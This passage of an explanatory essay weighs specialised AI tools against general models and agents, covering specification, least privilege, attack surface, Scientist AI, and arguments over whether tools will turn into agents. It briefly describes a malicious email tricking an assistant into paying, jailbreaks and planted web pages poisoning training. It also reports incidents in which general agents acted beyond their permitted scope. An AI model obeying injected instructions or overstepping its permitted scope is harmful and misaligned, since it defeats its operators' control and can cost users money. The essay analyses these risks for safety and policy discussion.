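The broader tools raised releases by more than autocomplete alone, which counts against the claim that specialised tools extend people's abilities most. But the agents also ran on newer and better models, so the difference may not come only from their breadth. The study also covers mainly public projects, not companies' private software, and it can't measure quality directly. Most importantly, none of the tools was a specialised model like AlphaFold, since all of them rely on language models trained on broad data.

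*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports a much smaller effect, a 3.6% rise in online code contributions, but this figure covers total output at a time when AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States. Experienced developers became more productive and moved more readily into new kinds of software, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. General models therefore seem to complement expertise in programming, at least for people who already have enough of it to recognise bad code.

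### Can people check a specialised tool more easily?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues emphasise specification, a precise statement of what a component does and what it can't do safely. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification before anyone runs it. Modern programming languages also reject some misuses automatically, such as passing a name to a function that expects a number. Nobody can check a system in these ways if its purpose is to help with anything.

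Engineers can also work out what access a system needs when its job is stated. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its job requires. A program that sorts photographs needs the photographs and a processor, but not the internet or the keyboard. If an attacker takes it over, the damage is limited to what the program can reach. An assistant that reads email, books travel and pays bills needs access to all three accounts, so a malicious email could trick it into making a payment.

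El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that general systems have a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker can interfere. A model that accepts long and varied inputs gives attackers more ways to write jailbreaks, messages designed to make it ignore its restrictions. A model trained on web pages of every kind may also learn from pages an attacker has planted, and the variety of the legitimate pages makes the planted ones harder to find.

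A model with more parameters can be harder to protect from false updates. Suppose a model with $d$ parameters learns by averaging many proposed updates, and each honest proposal differs from the true average by random noise of variance 1 in every parameter. A typical honest proposal is then about $\sqrt d$ from the true average, which is 10 for a hundred parameters and 1,000 for a million. A filter that removes unusually distant proposals must allow at least that distance. If one proposal in a hundred is false, and all the false ones lie that far away in the same direction, they move the average by 0.1 in the small model and by 10 in the large one.

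This argument is against large systems, and specialised systems such as recommendation engines can be as large as general ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also admit that many valuable tasks are hard to specify, including translation, content recommendation and drafting emails. A translation system is therefore specialised, but nobody can fully specify what it should do. Some tasks would need an extremely long description. The EU's AI Act runs to 144 pages and is still far from a formal specification. For other tasks, such as moderating hate speech, people disagree about the right answer.

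When a task has no formula for the right outcome, one proposal is to specify who decides, and how. No society has a formula for the right punishment for every crime, so laws and constitutions state who may set punishments and how people can change the rules. In a similar experiment, WeBuildAI, a food charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each had a say in how software chose who received the donated food. This approach could also work for a general system, so it isn't a reason to prefer specialised ones.

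Engineers normally state what a product is for and under what conditions it should work, then test it under those conditions. In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything for everyone, so trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe. They recommended that researchers build well-scoped systems instead.

Operators can restrict a general system too, for example by cutting off its internet access or limiting it to one folder. They can also check some of its results, such as a proof in Lean, as strictly as a specialised tool's. But each restriction stops the system from doing some of the tasks that made it worth having. Restrictions can also fail. In several incidents in 2026, general agents acted outside the scope their developers had permitted.

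### Tools and agents

Being specialised doesn't guarantee that a system leaves people to choose the ends. A recommendation engine has a single task, but the company that runs it decides what it should maximise, and its suggestions influence what users go on to want. Nor does a general system have to pursue ends. Breadth and autonomy are separate properties:

| | Gives answers | Acts without approval of each step |
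|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Protein predictor | Automatic lift |
| General | Chat model without tools | Agent with a computer and web access |

Drexler objects mainly to systems in the bottom right-hand corner, and he titled one chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He thinks separate services could do the same work, with more opportunities for competition and for components to check one another.

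In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another alternative, which they call Scientist AI. One part would form theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientist AI would have no goals and take no actions, but it could help scientists, or judge whether an agent's next step was too dangerous to allow. It would be a tool with very broad knowledge. Its supporters accept that agents are risky but do not conclude that systems should be narrow.

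Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 that developers should avoid combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A driverless car is autonomous and AlphaFold is very capable, but neither is general. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties, and would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to discourage systems that have all three.

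In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that such restraint might not last, because agents have two advantages over tools that only advise. The first is speed. A system that makes a hundred decisions at one second each finishes in under two minutes, but if a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the job takes about 52 minutes. The second is learning. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing power, so it may become better even at answering questions.

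Gwern argues that agents will displace tools, and Google's data centres fit the first part of his argument. In 2016 an AI system at Google recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and people applied them. Operators found that this took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly, within safety limits and under supervision. But the system still did only one job, so Gwern's argument can support specialised agents as much as general ones.

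The results of Demirer and colleagues can support either side of this dispute. Human review greatly reduced what the coding agents achieved, so a company has an incentive to remove it. But if the reviewers were catching serious errors, removing review would give the company more software and more faults. Drexler expects the pressure to remove human review to be strongest for quick, tactical decisions. In strategy, quality usually matters more than speed, and senior people have little reason to give up their authority. It is also technically hard to keep a system as a tool, because a short program can turn a chat model into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step and carrying out its answers.

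People can use a tool to do harm even if they make every decision themselves. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that, by reversing one setting, they had made their drug-discovery software seek molecules it predicted to be toxic instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more poisonous. In computer security, the program Mayhem won a 2016 contest in which machines found flaws in software, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. A program that finds flaws is as useful to someone who wants to exploit them as to someone who wants to repair them.

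Both programs were specialised, and both did what their users asked, so a precise specification would not have prevented harm. But a specialised tool does leave an attacker with more work to do. The drug-discovery software suggested molecules but could not help anyone obtain the ingredients or make the molecules, whereas a capable general model without effective safeguards might help with several of the steps.
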